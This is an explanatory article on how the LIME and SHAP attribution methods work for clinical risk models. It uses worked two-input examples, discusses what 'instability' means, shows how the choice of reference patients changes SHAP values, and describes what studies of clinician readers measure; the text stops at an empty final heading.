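# LIME and SHAP for non-expert users: how they work, how stable they are, and whether clinicians can read them

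## What LIME and SHAP are for, and who reads them

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) are methods for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models. Each gives every input a number for how much it raised or lowered the prediction. Both came out of the University of Washington, LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, and both work with any predictive model. In medicine, their results usually appear as a bar chart beside a risk score.

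Suppose a hospital runs a model that estimates each patient's risk of serious deterioration over the next day. For one patient it outputs 70%, with a bar chart underneath. A breathing rate of 28 has a long bar to the right, marked +22. Raised lactate, a blood measure that climbs when tissues are short of oxygen, has +18, and the patient's age has +14. A normal blood pressure has a short bar to the left, marked −4. If the chart comes from SHAP, the bars start from the model's average output over a set of reference patients. If that average is 20%, then 20 + 22 + 18 + 14 − 4 = 70. LIME can produce a similar chart, but its bars are the weights of a small linear model fitted around this patient, and they need not add up to 70.

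The patient is invented, but tools like this exist. *Machine Learning Prediction of Clostridioides difficile Infection in Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients* (2026) presents an application that estimates a patient's risk of a hospital infection and shows the SHAP values for that patient, with LIME as a second explanation of the same prediction.

A *black-box model* is a predictive model whose inner workings its user cannot see or cannot follow. Much hospital research relies on models that nobody can follow. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research* (Caterson, Lewin and Williamson, 2024) reviewed 76 papers, of which 51 had tried extreme gradient boosting and 50 had tried random forests. Both techniques combine the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. The field calls a model's inputs "features", so the number on each bar of the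 chart is a *feature attribution*. The chart as a whole is a *local explanation*, which means that it explains one prediction. A *global explanation* covers the model's behaviour across all patients, for instance by ranking the inputs by overall importance. The two can differ a good deal. Kidney function might top the ranking for the whole hospital but have no visible bar on this patient's chart.

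### Explaining a model and explaining a disease

All of these numbers describe the model. A bar of +18 for lactate means that this patient's lactate raised the model's output. It does not mean that lactate is making the patient worse, or that lowering it would help. *Predicting complications after hepatectomy for hepatocellular carcinoma*, a 2026 review of prediction in liver surgery, states that SHAP values describe how variables influence predictions within a fitted model and do not establish that changing those variables would change the patient's risk.

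The difference is clearest when the model is bad. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the outcome. A correct explanation of a model trained on such data would show a long bar for the ID number. That would help whoever has to repair the model, but it would have no medical value.

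In *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, Suleiman, Garba and colleagues (2026) examined 169 studies and found that 122 classified disease already present at the time of measurement. Explanations of such models often highlight creatinine and related measures, which are used to make the diagnosis. A nephrologist may therefore learn nothing new from an accurate attribution. Hurried readers are not the only ones who take an explanation of the model for an explanation of the disease. Caterson's review found that most of its 76 papers stressed explanation methods as an aid to causal reasoning, especially in work on COVID-19 from when doctors knew little about the illness.

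### The doctor in the LIME paper

The idea that doctors would read these charts dates from the paper that introduced LIME. In it, Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate the method with a model that predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and "no fatigue" as evidence against it, and the doctor uses these weighted symptoms to decide whether to trust the prediction.

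For this to work, the explanation has to match the model's behaviour near the case being explained, a property called *local fidelity*. The doctor also has to know enough about flu to notice when the listed reasons are poor. The paper distinguishes trusting a single prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model enough to put it into use, and it offers a handful of explained cases to help with the second decision. The authors chose the format to suit its readers, suggesting that machine learning practitioners may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network (a diagram of probabilistic dependences), while laymen may be more comfortable with a few weighted features. The doctor was only an illustration, and the people in the paper's experiments worked with text and image classifiers.

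A year later Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME and five other methods all explain a prediction as a constant plus one number per input. They proved that only one way of setting those numbers satisfies three conditions they thought desirable, including that the numbers add up exactly to the prediction. SHAP is designed to calculate those numbers. LIME's usual settings, which they call heuristic, do not in general produce them.

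### How often clinical papers use them

SHAP has become the usual choice in clinical papers that explain their models, with LIME well behind. SHAP's share depends on which papers a reviewer counts. Caterson and colleagues included only papers that already used an explanation method of this general type. Shiddik (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, did the same but defined the type more loosely. Other reviewers chose papers by medical topic and then looked for explanations in them. Their reviews are *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models for Clinical Depression* (Trelles, Fontaines Ruiz and Ponce Rojo, 2025), *Machine Learning for the Analysis of Healthy Lifestyle Data* (Estrella, Capdevila and colleagues, 2026) and *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* (2026). In the table, a paper that used both methods counts in both columns.

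| Review | Papers | With any explanation method | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caterson and colleagues, health records | 76 | 76 (a condition of entry) | 63 | 8 |
| Shiddik, healthcare in general | 70 | 70 (a condition of entry) | 38 | 21 |
| Trelles and colleagues, depression | 20 | 18 | 15 | 4 |
| Estrella and colleagues, lifestyle and health | 65 | 22 | 21 | 1 |
| *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* | 121 | 61 | 9 | 1 |
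| Suleiman and colleagues, kidney disease | 169 | 16 | 7 | 2 |

The 83% share for SHAP in health-record research is thus based only on papers that used some explanation method. Among the kidney studies, the share is about 4%. Palliative care researchers mostly used simple rankings of input importance, which appeared in 45 papers. LIME's frequent appearance in Shiddik's sample should be treated with some caution because the sample includes surveys and conceptual papers, and surveys tend to mention every well-known method.

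SHAP charts for a single patient are less common than SHAP itself. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit*, found that 64 of 75 sepsis studies included explanations, most often from SHAP, but the studies usually gave a ranking for the whole model. In the health-record review, 30 of the 76 papers showed SHAP values for an individual. Frequent use also doesn't show that clinicians can read the results. Suleiman and colleagues found that none of the kidney studies that explained their models had comprehensively tested the explanations with clinicians.

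### Three kinds of non-expert

The word "non-expert" covers very different people in this literature. Lay people, including patients, may know neither the subject nor the method. A patient looking at the deterioration chart cannot judge whether a long bar for lactate is plausible, so they cannot do the check that the flu doctor does.

Data scientists who are new to explanation methods know what a feature is and have seen many regression coefficients, so they are likely to mistake a SHAP value for a coefficient, which it resembles. They may also know nothing about clinical features such as lactate.

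Clinicians are experts in medicine but novices in LIME and SHAP. A nurse or doctor sees at once that a breathing rate of 28 is alarming, but may not know what average the bars in a SHAP chart start from. Trelles and colleagues warn that SHAP explanations can be hard for clinicians without technical training to understand, particularly when many inputs interact. Medical knowledge lets a clinician recognize that a patient ID number is meaningless as a predictor, but it also makes it easy to invent a physiological explanation for a bar that reflects only a quirk of the data. Results from one group are therefore weak evidence about another, so it is important to check who the "users" in a study were.

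### Four things called instability

Critics often call these explanations unstable, and they can mean any of four things.

*Run-to-run instability* means that the same method gives different explanations when run again on the same model and the same case. A doctor might see lactate ranked as the most important input, then see age ranked first five minutes later, with no new data. This can happen with LIME because each run uses a new random set of *perturbations*, altered copies of the case that the software feeds to the model to see how the output changes. Repeated runs can therefore rank the inputs differently for the same patient, as *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* (2026) notes. Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Ribeiro and colleagues called LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because it weights the copies by their closeness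 to the case. Trelles and colleagues call the instability inherent and say it is why so few depression researchers use LIME.

*Input sensitivity* means that two nearly identical cases get different explanations. Suppose two patients differ only in breathing rate, 28 for one and 29 for the other, and the model outputs 70% and 71%, but breathing rate ranks first in one chart and lactate in the other. This is not necessarily a fault in the explanation. If the model gives lactate more weight once breathing rate reaches 29, a faithful explanation should change there too.

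*Setting sensitivity* means that the explanation changes when a setting changes. One such setting in LIME is the width of the *proximity kernel*, the rule that gives nearer perturbations more weight. An important one in SHAP is the *background data*, the reference cases from which the method takes values for inputs it treats as absent. Our patient's lactate stands out when compared with all hospital admissions, but its bar shrinks when the comparison is with intensive care patients, many of whom also have high lactate. Both charts are valid, but a reader needs to know which comparison was used. Published work seldom gives these details. Of all the papers using SHAP or LIME in the review by Caterson and colleagues, only one reported the adjustable settings it used.

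*Disagreement between methods* means that LIME and SHAP explain the same prediction differently, for example when SHAP ranks breathing rate first and LIME ranks lactate first. Since the two methods compute different quantities, disagreement alone does not show that either has failed.

Researchers sometimes confuse agreement between methods with stability. One of the health-record papers compared SHAP and LIME explanations, found them similar and cited this as support for their "stability". But agreement between the two methods in one comparison doesn't show whether either would give the same explanation if run again.

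### What studies of readers measure

Studies of readers also differ in what they count as success. *Evaluating Explanation Performance for Clinical Decision Support Systems for Non-imaging Data*, by Roychowdhury, Lanfranchi and Mazumdar, reviews work on explanation quality, clinical decision-making, trust and usability. Four terms distinguish most results. *Comprehension* is what a reader can correctly infer from an explanation. Testing it requires questions with right answers, such as which input lowered the risk. *Explanation satisfaction* is how clear or useful the reader says the explanation is. *Trust* is the reader's belief that a prediction, or the model behind it, is good enough to act on. *Reliance* is how far the reader's decision follows the model's advice, whether the advice is right or wrong.

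A doctor can find the deterioration chart clear and still misread the lactate bar as a reason to treat lactate. A questionnaire about clarity would measure the doctor's satisfaction with the chart but would not reveal the misunderstanding.

Understanding an explanation can lower a reader's trust in a model, and sometimes it should. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christian and atheist with 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME showed that it depended on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either topic. Anyone who understands that explanation ought to trust the classifier less. The hepatitis C paper cites a 2024 review of 52 articles on LIME in medical imaging, which concluded that the explanations helped clinicians interpret models' decisions and made them more confident in those decisions. That rise in confidence is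 hard to interpret without knowing whether the decisions were right, because confidence in a wrong decision is dangerous.

Finally, reliance is a behavior, and it can differ from what a person believes. A junior doctor may doubt the 70% but escalate care because hospital protocol requires it, while a consultant who had already reached the same view may trust the figure completely and change nothing. High reliance isn't necessarily good either. If the model is wrong about three patients in ten, a doctor who always follows it makes all three mistakes. An experiment can detect this over-reliance only if it includes cases in which the model's advice is wrong.

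## How LIME builds an explanation

The small linear model behind a LIME chart is a *surrogate model*, a simple model that approximates the black-box model near one case. The meaning of its weights depends on the data used to fit it. Almost all of those data are artificial, consisting of thousands of perturbations, each paired with the black-box model's output. Ribeiro and colleagues described the procedure for text and images. The version for tables of numbers, which most hospital risk models require, follows the same outline but changes several steps in ways that affect how a clinician should read the bars.

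### Altering the case

LIME first describes the case as a list of on/off features that a person can understand, which Ribeiro and colleagues call the *interpretable representation*. For a text, each feature is a word, set to 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is missing. For an image, each feature is a patch of similar pixels, and 0 means that the patch is greyed out. The black-box model can still use inputs that people can't read, such as the long lists of numbers that represent words in many language systems. But the explanation covers only the listed features. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro, where greying out patches can't reveal that the overall tint is the reason.

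The original case has every switch at 1. LIME makes each perturbation by turning off a random selection of switches and converting the result back into a form the model accepts. It then records the model's output. Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* shows this with a seven-word YouTube comment that invites people to visit a channel. A spam filter gives the comment a 0.99 probability of being spam. In the altered copies Molnar prints, the probability stays at 0.99 when the word "channel!" remains and falls to 0.17 when it is missing, so "channel!" gets a large weight. For a harmless comment from the same dataset, no deletion changes the prediction, and all the weights are zero.

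LIME works with any model because it uses only the model's outputs, but it needs many of them. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained one prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one prediction of Inception, a large image-recognition network, took about ten minutes.

### Weighting the copies and fitting the surrogate

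A comment with one word missing is closer to the original than a comment with five words missing, and LIME gives it more weight. The proximity kernel in the paper is

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where x is the original case, z is an altered copy, D is the distance between them and σ is the kernel width. An unaltered copy has distance 0 and weight 1, and the weight falls towards 0 as the distance grows. With a large σ, distant copies count almost as much as near ones.

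*Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), the first mathematical analysis of LIME, explains why very wide and very narrow kernels both cause trouble. With a very wide kernel, the surrogate has to imitate the whole black-box model, which it is too simple to do. With a very narrow one, only copies that match the case on every switch still count, so the surrogate has nothing to compare and becomes a constant. Molnar considers the choice of neighbourhood LIME's biggest problem on tables of numbers, and can only suggest trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense.

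LIME then looks for the surrogate that best balances accuracy against simplicity. Formally, the explanation is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here f is the black-box model, G is the set of candidate surrogates, and g is one of them. In practice G contains only linear models, which multiply each switch by a weight and add up the results. "Argmin" means the g that makes the quantity in brackets as small as possible, and ξ(x) is that g. The first term, L, is the loss, which measures how badly g imitates f near x:

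L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) [ f(z) − g(z′) ]²

For every copy, LIME subtracts the surrogate's output from the black-box model's output, squares the difference and multiplies it by the copy's weight. (The symbol z′ is the copy written as switches, and z is the same copy in the form that the black-box model accepts.)

The second term, Ω(g), penalizes complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use it to cap the surrogate at K inputs, a number the user chooses. The penalty is zero up to that limit and infinite above it. Trying every set of K inputs would take too long, so they select the inputs with Lasso, a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. A weighted least-squares fit on the selected inputs then gives the final weights. A small K makes the chart easy to read but can hide inputs that matter, so an input with no bar may still have affected the prediction.

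### A model with two risk factors

The whole calculation fits on a page if the model has only two inputs. Let A be 1 if a patient has high creatinine, a sign that the kidneys are failing, and 0 otherwise. Let B be 1 if the patient has low blood pressure. An invented model calculates

Risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

The last term is an *interaction*, which adds 0.30 only when both problems are present. Our patient has both, so the risk is 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.70.

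Two switches allow only four copies, including the unaltered one. If D² is the number of switches that differ and σ is about 1.2, each change halves the weight, which gives weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25. K is 2, so there is nothing to select. LIME has to find an intercept c and two weights a and b that minimize

(0.70 − c − a − b)² + 0.5(0.30 − c − a)² + 0.5(0.20 − c − b)² + 0.25(0.10 − c)²

The minimum is at a = 0.40, b = 0.30 and c = −0.033.

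| Copy | A | B | Weight | Model's risk | Surrogate's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both problems (the patient) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.667 |
| High creatinine only | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.367 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.033 |

The surrogate is wrong on every row, including the patient's own, and on the last row it gives an impossible negative risk. No choice of a, b and c would fit every row. In the model, high creatinine adds 0.50 when blood pressure is low (from 0.20 to 0.70) but only 0.20 when it is normal (from 0.10 to 0.30), whereas a linear surrogate has one number for both situations. That number is the weighted average (2 × 0.50 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.40, because the copies with low blood pressure carry twice the weight. Similarly, low blood pressure adds 0.40 or 0.10 depending on creatinine, and the weighted average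 is (2 × 0.40 + 0.10) / 3 = 0.30.

The chart would show two bars, +0.40 and +0.30. They add up to the patient's risk of 0.70 only by coincidence, since the surrogate also includes the intercept. If all four copies had counted equally, the bars would have been +0.35 and +0.25. A doctor might also take the +0.40 to mean that the model would have given this patient 0.30 without the high creatinine, when it would have given 0.20. The chart would not show that the patient's two problems reinforce each other.

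### What changes for tables of numbers

A switch can show whether a word is present in a text, but a patient always has some blood pressure, so switches for continuous inputs work differently. According to LIME's documentation, the Python package by default splits each continuous input into quartiles, four ranges that each hold about a quarter of the training data. A switch is 1 if the copy's value falls in the same range as the patient's value, and 0 otherwise.

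The deterioration patient has a breathing rate of 28. If the quartile boundaries in the training data are 16, 18 and 22, the label beside the bar will be "breathing rate > 22". A patient breathing 17 times a minute would get "16 < breathing rate ≤ 18". Garreau and von Luxburg, who analysed this default version in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), think such ranges are a large part of LIME's appeal, because a range is more informative than the bare name of an input. But the ranges come from the training data, so a boundary at 22 doesn't mean that the model or any doctor treats 22 as a threshold. Patients with rates of 23 and 40 would get the same label.

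LIME also generates the perturbations differently, drawing a new value for each input instead of starting from the patient's values and switching some off. It picks one of the input's four ranges at random, then draws a value from a bell curve cut off at the edges of that range, using the mean and spread of the training data within it. A copy of our patient may thus have a breathing rate of 17, a lactate from the top quartile and an age of 35.

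This procedure has two weaknesses. First, LIME draws each input separately, so it ignores correlations between inputs. If a model used both systolic and diastolic blood pressure, some copies could have a diastolic pressure higher than the systolic one, which is impossible in a real patient. The model's outputs for those copies would still help determine the bars. Second, LIME spreads the copies over the whole training population instead of clustering them around the patient. Molnar calls this problematic but notes that it makes some copies more likely to get a different prediction from the patient's, and LIME needs such differences to learn from.

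Only the proximity weights can make the result local, and by default they favour nearby copies only weakly. In a copy of the package's source code, the file *lime tabular* sets the kernel to the square root of the paper's formula, or exp(−D²/(2σ²)), where D² is again the number of switches that differ and σ is 0.75 times the square root of the number of inputs. A copy that differs from the patient on every input therefore has a weight of exp(−1/1.125), or about 0.41, however many inputs there are, compared with 1 for an exact match. A typical copy shares the patient's quartile on only a quarter of the inputs, and its weight is about 0.51.

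The table compares the paper's recipe with the current Python defaults for tables of numbers.

| Step | LIME paper (text and images) | Python software (tables) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of a 1 | Word or image patch is present | Value is in the same quartile as the patient's |
| Perturbations | Random parts of the case switched off | Every input drawn anew, using training statistics |
| Weight | exp(−D²/σ²), σ not fixed | exp(−D²/(2σ²)), σ = 0.75 × √(number of inputs) |
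| Inputs shown | At most K, selected by Lasso | At most 10, those with the largest weights |
| Final fit | Weighted least squares | Weighted ridge regression |

The software draws 5,000 perturbations by default. If the user wants six inputs or fewer, it selects them by adding one at a time to the surrogate. It fits the surrogate with ridge regression, which discourages large coefficients, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that with the default penalty and thousands of perturbations, the result is practically the same as ordinary least squares.

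Default settings differ in other software. The R version of LIME also uses four quantile bins (R Documentation, *lime*) and 5,000 perturbations. But its manual, *Package {lime}*, lists the default distance measure as Gower distance, which is designed for mixtures of numbers and categories, and it has no default for the number of inputs to show. A paper that reports only that it "used LIME" therefore doesn't fully specify the calculation.

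### How to read a bar and its chart

With quartile binning, a bar measures the difference between two averages. By Garreau and von Luxburg's formula, when the kernel is very wide, the bar for "breathing rate > 22" is the model's average output over copies with a breathing rate in that range, minus its average output over all other copies. A weight of +0.22 means that the first average is 22 percentage points higher. With a narrower kernel, copies that resemble the patient count more in the averages, as in the two-factor example.

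So the bar doesn't show the effect of one extra breath per minute. It also isn't a comparison with a normal breathing rate, because "any other range" includes abnormally low rates.

Users can turn the binning off. Each weight is then a slope that shows how much the surrogate's output changes when an input rises by one standard deviation of the training data, as Patel notes in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). A bar of +0.22 for breathing rate would mean that the output rises by 22 points for each such increase. Readers can usually tell which mode is in use from the labels, because only binned inputs have ranges beside them.

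The Python package's standard chart has three parts, which *Why model why?* (2020) illustrates with a model that predicts whether it will rain tomorrow in Australia. The left part shows the model's own probabilities, 83% for no rain and 17% for rain. The centre shows the bars, longest first. The longest, wind gust speed, points towards no rain, and the second, afternoon humidity, points towards rain. The right part is a table of that day's values, such as a maximum temperature of 21.5°C, each coloured by the outcome it supports.

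The left panel comes from the black-box model and the central panel from the surrogate, but the chart does not mark the difference. The numbers in the central panel are regression weights, which can be negative in the underlying fit, but they look like probabilities, and *Why model why?* calls the panel the "feature probabilities". The paper explained a logistic regression and three tree-based models, all in the same layout, with nothing to show which type of model was being explained.

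### How closely the surrogate fits

Ribeiro and colleagues warned that if the black-box model is highly non-linear even close to the case, no linear explanation may be faithful to it. They suggested estimating the faithfulness on the perturbations and showing the estimate to the user. The software does calculate one, a weighted R²:

R² = 1 − (weighted squared error of the surrogate) / (weighted squared variation of the model's output)

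An R² of 1 means that the surrogate reproduces the model's output on every copy, and 0 means that it does no better than a constant. In the two-factor example the error is 0.010 and the variation is 0.135, so R² is 0.93, which is high even though the surrogate misses the interaction completely. R² is an average over all the copies, so a high value does not guarantee a close match for the patient in question. To check that match, one can compare the surrogate's prediction for the patient, which the software also returns, with the model's (0.667 against 0.70 here). The chart's three standard parts include neither R² nor the surrogate's prediction, so a clinician will see them only if somebody adds them.

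Surrogates for realistic models often fit much less well. Patel trained a random forest on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and explained its predictions for 120 people. With binning off, the median R² was 0.545, and a fifth of the explanations scored below 0.5. With the default binning, the median was about 0.62, so the typical surrogate still left more than a third of the variation in the model's output unexplained. Results may differ on hospital records, but random forests are among the most common models in clinical papers, and readers have no reason to assume that the surrogate behind a LIME chart fits closely.

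A low R² is a good reason to distrust the bars, but a high R² is a weaker reason to trust them, because it measures how well the surrogate fits the copies LIME happened to draw, not whether another draw would produce the same bars. In the two-factor model, if LIME drew only three of the four copies (the patient, high creatinine only, and low blood pressure only), a linear surrogate could match them exactly, with 0.50 for creatinine and 0.40 for blood pressure. If the third copy were instead the one with neither problem, the surrogate could also match all three exactly, but with 0.20 for creatinine and 0.40 for blood pressure. R² is 1 in both cases, even though the ranking of the two inputs reverses. With 5,000 copies, the differences between draws are far smaller, but R² still does not measure them.

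R² can also stay nearly the same when an explanation changes for reasons other than random draws. In one test, Patel kept the census model the same but replaced each person's age with the midpoint of one of three broad age bands. LIME's weight for age typically moved about three times as much as when Patel reran LIME on the original data, but the median R² only went from 0.545 to 0.544.

Using more perturbations can make LIME's explanations more consistent without making them match the model more closely. LIME's weights settle towards fixed values as the number of perturbations grows, which Garreau and von Luxburg proved for the default version without the ridge penalty. Their earlier analysis, *Explaining the Explainer*, showed that the surrogate's error at the case being explained does not generally shrink to zero.

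## How SHAP builds an explanation

A SHAP chart starts from the *base value*, the model's average output over the reference patients. SHAP then gives each input a share of the difference between the base value and this patient's prediction. The rule for setting the shares comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who studied in the early 1950s how people could fairly divide what they had earned together. According to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko brought the rule to machine learning in 2010, and it spread after Lundberg and Lee published their paper and software.

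### Adding the inputs one at a time

Under Shapley's rule, the members of a group join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in the total when they join. This change, the member's *marginal contribution*, depends on who has already joined, so the rule averages it over every possible joining order.

For a prediction, the members are the inputs and the total is the model's output. An input that has joined takes the patient's value, and one that has not takes its value from the background data. Recall the invented model with two risk factors, high creatinine (A) and low blood pressure (B):

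Risk = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.30AB

Our patient has both problems and a risk of 0.70. If the reference is a patient with neither, the output starts at 0.10, and the two inputs can be added in either order.

| Order | High creatinine adds | Low blood pressure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30) | 0.40 (from 0.30 to 0.70) |
| Blood pressure first | 0.50 (from 0.20 to 0.70) | 0.10 (from 0.10 to 0.20) |
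| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The base value and the two SHAP values add up to the prediction (0.10 + 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.70). The interaction of 0.30 goes to whichever input is added second, so averaging over both orders gives each input half of it.

The general formula is

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the SHAP value of input i, and M is the number of inputs. S, called a *coalition*, is any set of inputs that does not include i, and |S| is its size. The quantity v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the others have background values. The last bracket is therefore the marginal contribution of i to S. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i. With two inputs, this share is always one half.

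For the same patient, LIME's values were 0.40 and 0.30, which are the weights of the linear model that best imitates the black-box model near this patient. SHAP's values, 0.35 and 0.25, must add up to the 60 percentage points that separate this patient from the reference patient.

Like LIME's bar, SHAP's bar for creatinine does not show what the model would output if the patient's creatinine were normal. Subtracting the bar's value from the prediction gives 0.35, but the model would output 0.20.

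### What the uniqueness theorem covers

Lundberg and Lee's argument for SHAP rests on three conditions. The first, *local accuracy*, means that the base value and the bars add up exactly to the prediction. LIME's surrogate failed this condition in the two-factor example. The second, *missingness*, means that an input absent from the original case gets zero, such as a word that does not occur in a comment. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) call missingness a trivial property that all the earlier methods had.

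*Consistency* means that if a model changes so that an input's marginal contribution stays the same or grows for every combination of the other inputs, that input's bar must not shrink. Saabas, an older method for decision trees, breaks this condition because it considers only the order in which the tree uses the inputs. In the two-factor model, using only the order with creatinine first would give creatinine 0.20 and blood pressure 0.40, although creatinine has the larger effect. Lundberg and colleagues showed that a change to a model can make an input clearly more important while its Saabas value falls.

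Lundberg and Lee's proof that only Shapley values meet all three conditions holds "for a given simplified input mapping", so somebody must first decide what happens to the model's input when a feature is absent. The theorem establishes how to divide the total once v(S) is known for every coalition, but not what v(S) should be.

Campbell, Roder and colleagues (2021), in *Exact Shapley Values for Local and Model-True Explanations of Decision Tree Ensembles*, note that the Shapley values one can generate for a single model are "far from unique". Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, compared eight variants, all of which follow Shapley's rule. Some fill in absent inputs with fixed values, some use values from randomly chosen cases, and others use values from cases that resemble the one being explained or that received a particular output from the model.

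The theorem also assumes that an explanation should give one number per input. In the two-factor model, that format hides the interaction, as it did with LIME. Lundberg and colleagues therefore proposed SHAP interaction values, which report an effect for each input alone and for each pair. For our patient, these would be 0.20 for creatinine, 0.10 for blood pressure and 0.30 for the combination. They are more informative, but a model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs, far too many for a bedside chart.

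### Changing the reference patients

Now suppose every reference patient has low blood pressure but normal creatinine. The base value rises to 0.20. Replacing a reference patient's blood pressure with our patient's changes nothing, because both are low, so blood pressure gets 0. Replacing creatinine raises the output from 0.20 to 0.70 whichever feature is replaced first, so creatinine gets 0.50.

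Real reference groups contain a mix of patients. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that the SHAP values for a reference group are the average of the values obtained by using each member alone as the reference. If half of the reference patients have neither problem and half have only low blood pressure, creatinine gets (0.35 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.425.

| Reference patients | Base value | High creatinine | Low blood pressure | Prediction |
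|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Low blood pressure only | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Half of each | 0.15 | 0.425 | 0.125 | 0.70 |
| Both problems | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |

The patient and the model are the same in every row, and every row is correct. A doctor who saw only the second row could easily conclude that the model had not used the patient's blood pressure. The last row has no bars, even though the patient is at high risk, because the reference patients are at equally high risk.

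A bar can even change direction when the comparison group changes. For a linear model with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee showed that the SHAP value is the coefficient multiplied by the difference between the patient's value and the average value. Suppose each extra breath per minute adds one percentage point of risk. A patient with a breathing rate of 24 gets +6 compared with ward patients who average 18, but −3 compared with intensive care patients who average 27. The coefficient is one point per breath in both charts, so a data scientist who reads a SHAP value as a coefficient will misread both.

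SHAP values depend on the choice of reference group, and no choice is neutral. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows this with a simple linear model. When the reference group is a single row of zeros, each input's SHAP value equals what it adds to the output. When the reference group is 100 random rows with values between 0 and 10, the SHAP values are very different. Zeros work well there only because whoever chose them knew how the model was built. In a hospital model, zeros would be a poor choice because they would include an unrealistic breathing rate of zero.

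The choice of background matters more when the candidate groups differ more. *RelShap* (2026) argues that taking the background from the training data or the full dataset makes a negligible difference, provided the two have similar distributions. That should reassure anyone choosing between two large samples of the same admissions, but it does not help with a choice between all admissions and intensive care patients. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) states that readers need access to the background distribution to interpret SHAP values usefully.

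Even a summary of the same group can change what SHAP estimates. For large problems, the SHAP documentation suggests replacing the background data with a single reference case or with a summary made by k-means, which condenses many cases into a few typical ones. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a condensed background changes the values SHAP is trying to estimate, so more computation would not recover the results for the full data. In the census experiment described earlier, Patel used 40 real people as the background for SHAP because averaging the numerical codes for occupations could have produced a reference person with no occupation.

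### KernelSHAP

*KernelSHAP* is the version of SHAP that works with any model. It uses LIME's weighted regression, with different choices for the parts that LIME sets by rule of thumb. It drops the complexity penalty, and it fills in absent inputs from the background data, averaging the model's output over the background rows. It also replaces LIME's proximity kernel with the Shapley kernel:

π(z′) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |z′|) × |z′| × (M − |z′|) ]

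Here |z′| is the number of inputs that keep the patient's values, and C(M, |z′|) is the number of ways to choose that many inputs from M. LIME's kernel gives more weight to copies that resemble the patient, while the Shapley kernel gives more weight to copies that keep nearly all or nearly none of the patient's values. With ten inputs, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, and a copy that keeps five has a weight of about 0.0014, 70 times smaller.

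The formula divides by zero when a copy keeps none or all of the patient's values, so the weight for that copy is infinite. Covert and Lee (2020) explain in *Improving KernelSHAP* that these infinite weights act as constraints. These constraints force the regression to match the base value and the patient's prediction exactly, which gives SHAP its local accuracy.

The two-factor model shows how this works. With the healthy reference patient, the constraints fix the intercept at 0.10 and require the two weights a and b to add up to 0.60. The two remaining copies each have a weight of 0.5, so the regression minimizes

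0.5(0.30 − 0.10 − a)² + 0.5(0.20 − 0.10 − b)²

Without the constraint, the best values would be a = 0.20 and b = 0.10, whose sum is 0.30 short of the required total. Least squares divides the shortfall equally, giving a = 0.35 and b = 0.25, the same as the average over orders.

LIME's regression also gave 0.35 and 0.25 when all four copies counted equally, but the two methods don't generally agree when a model has more than two inputs. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three problems are all present and 0 otherwise. For a patient with all three, an equally weighted regression gives each problem 0.25, so the bars add up to only 0.75. Shapley's rule gives each problem a third, so the bars add up to the model's output of 1.

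The number of coalitions doubles with every added input, from 1,024 for ten inputs to more than a million for 20. According to the SHAP documentation, the software by default evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus twice the number of inputs, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to 11 inputs. With 12 or more it has to sample, so repeated runs can give somewhat different bars. For up to eight inputs, the R package kernelshap calculates values that are exact for the chosen background data. Beyond that, it uses a partly sampled method.

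Each coalition also needs one model output per background row. Patel's setup, with 1,500 coalitions and 40 background rows, took about 2.5 seconds per explanation. To simplify the result, recent versions of the Python software keep only the ten strongest inputs by default. In a model with 30 inputs, at least 20 therefore get a SHAP value of exactly zero, even if some had a small effect on the prediction.

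### A shortcut for tree models

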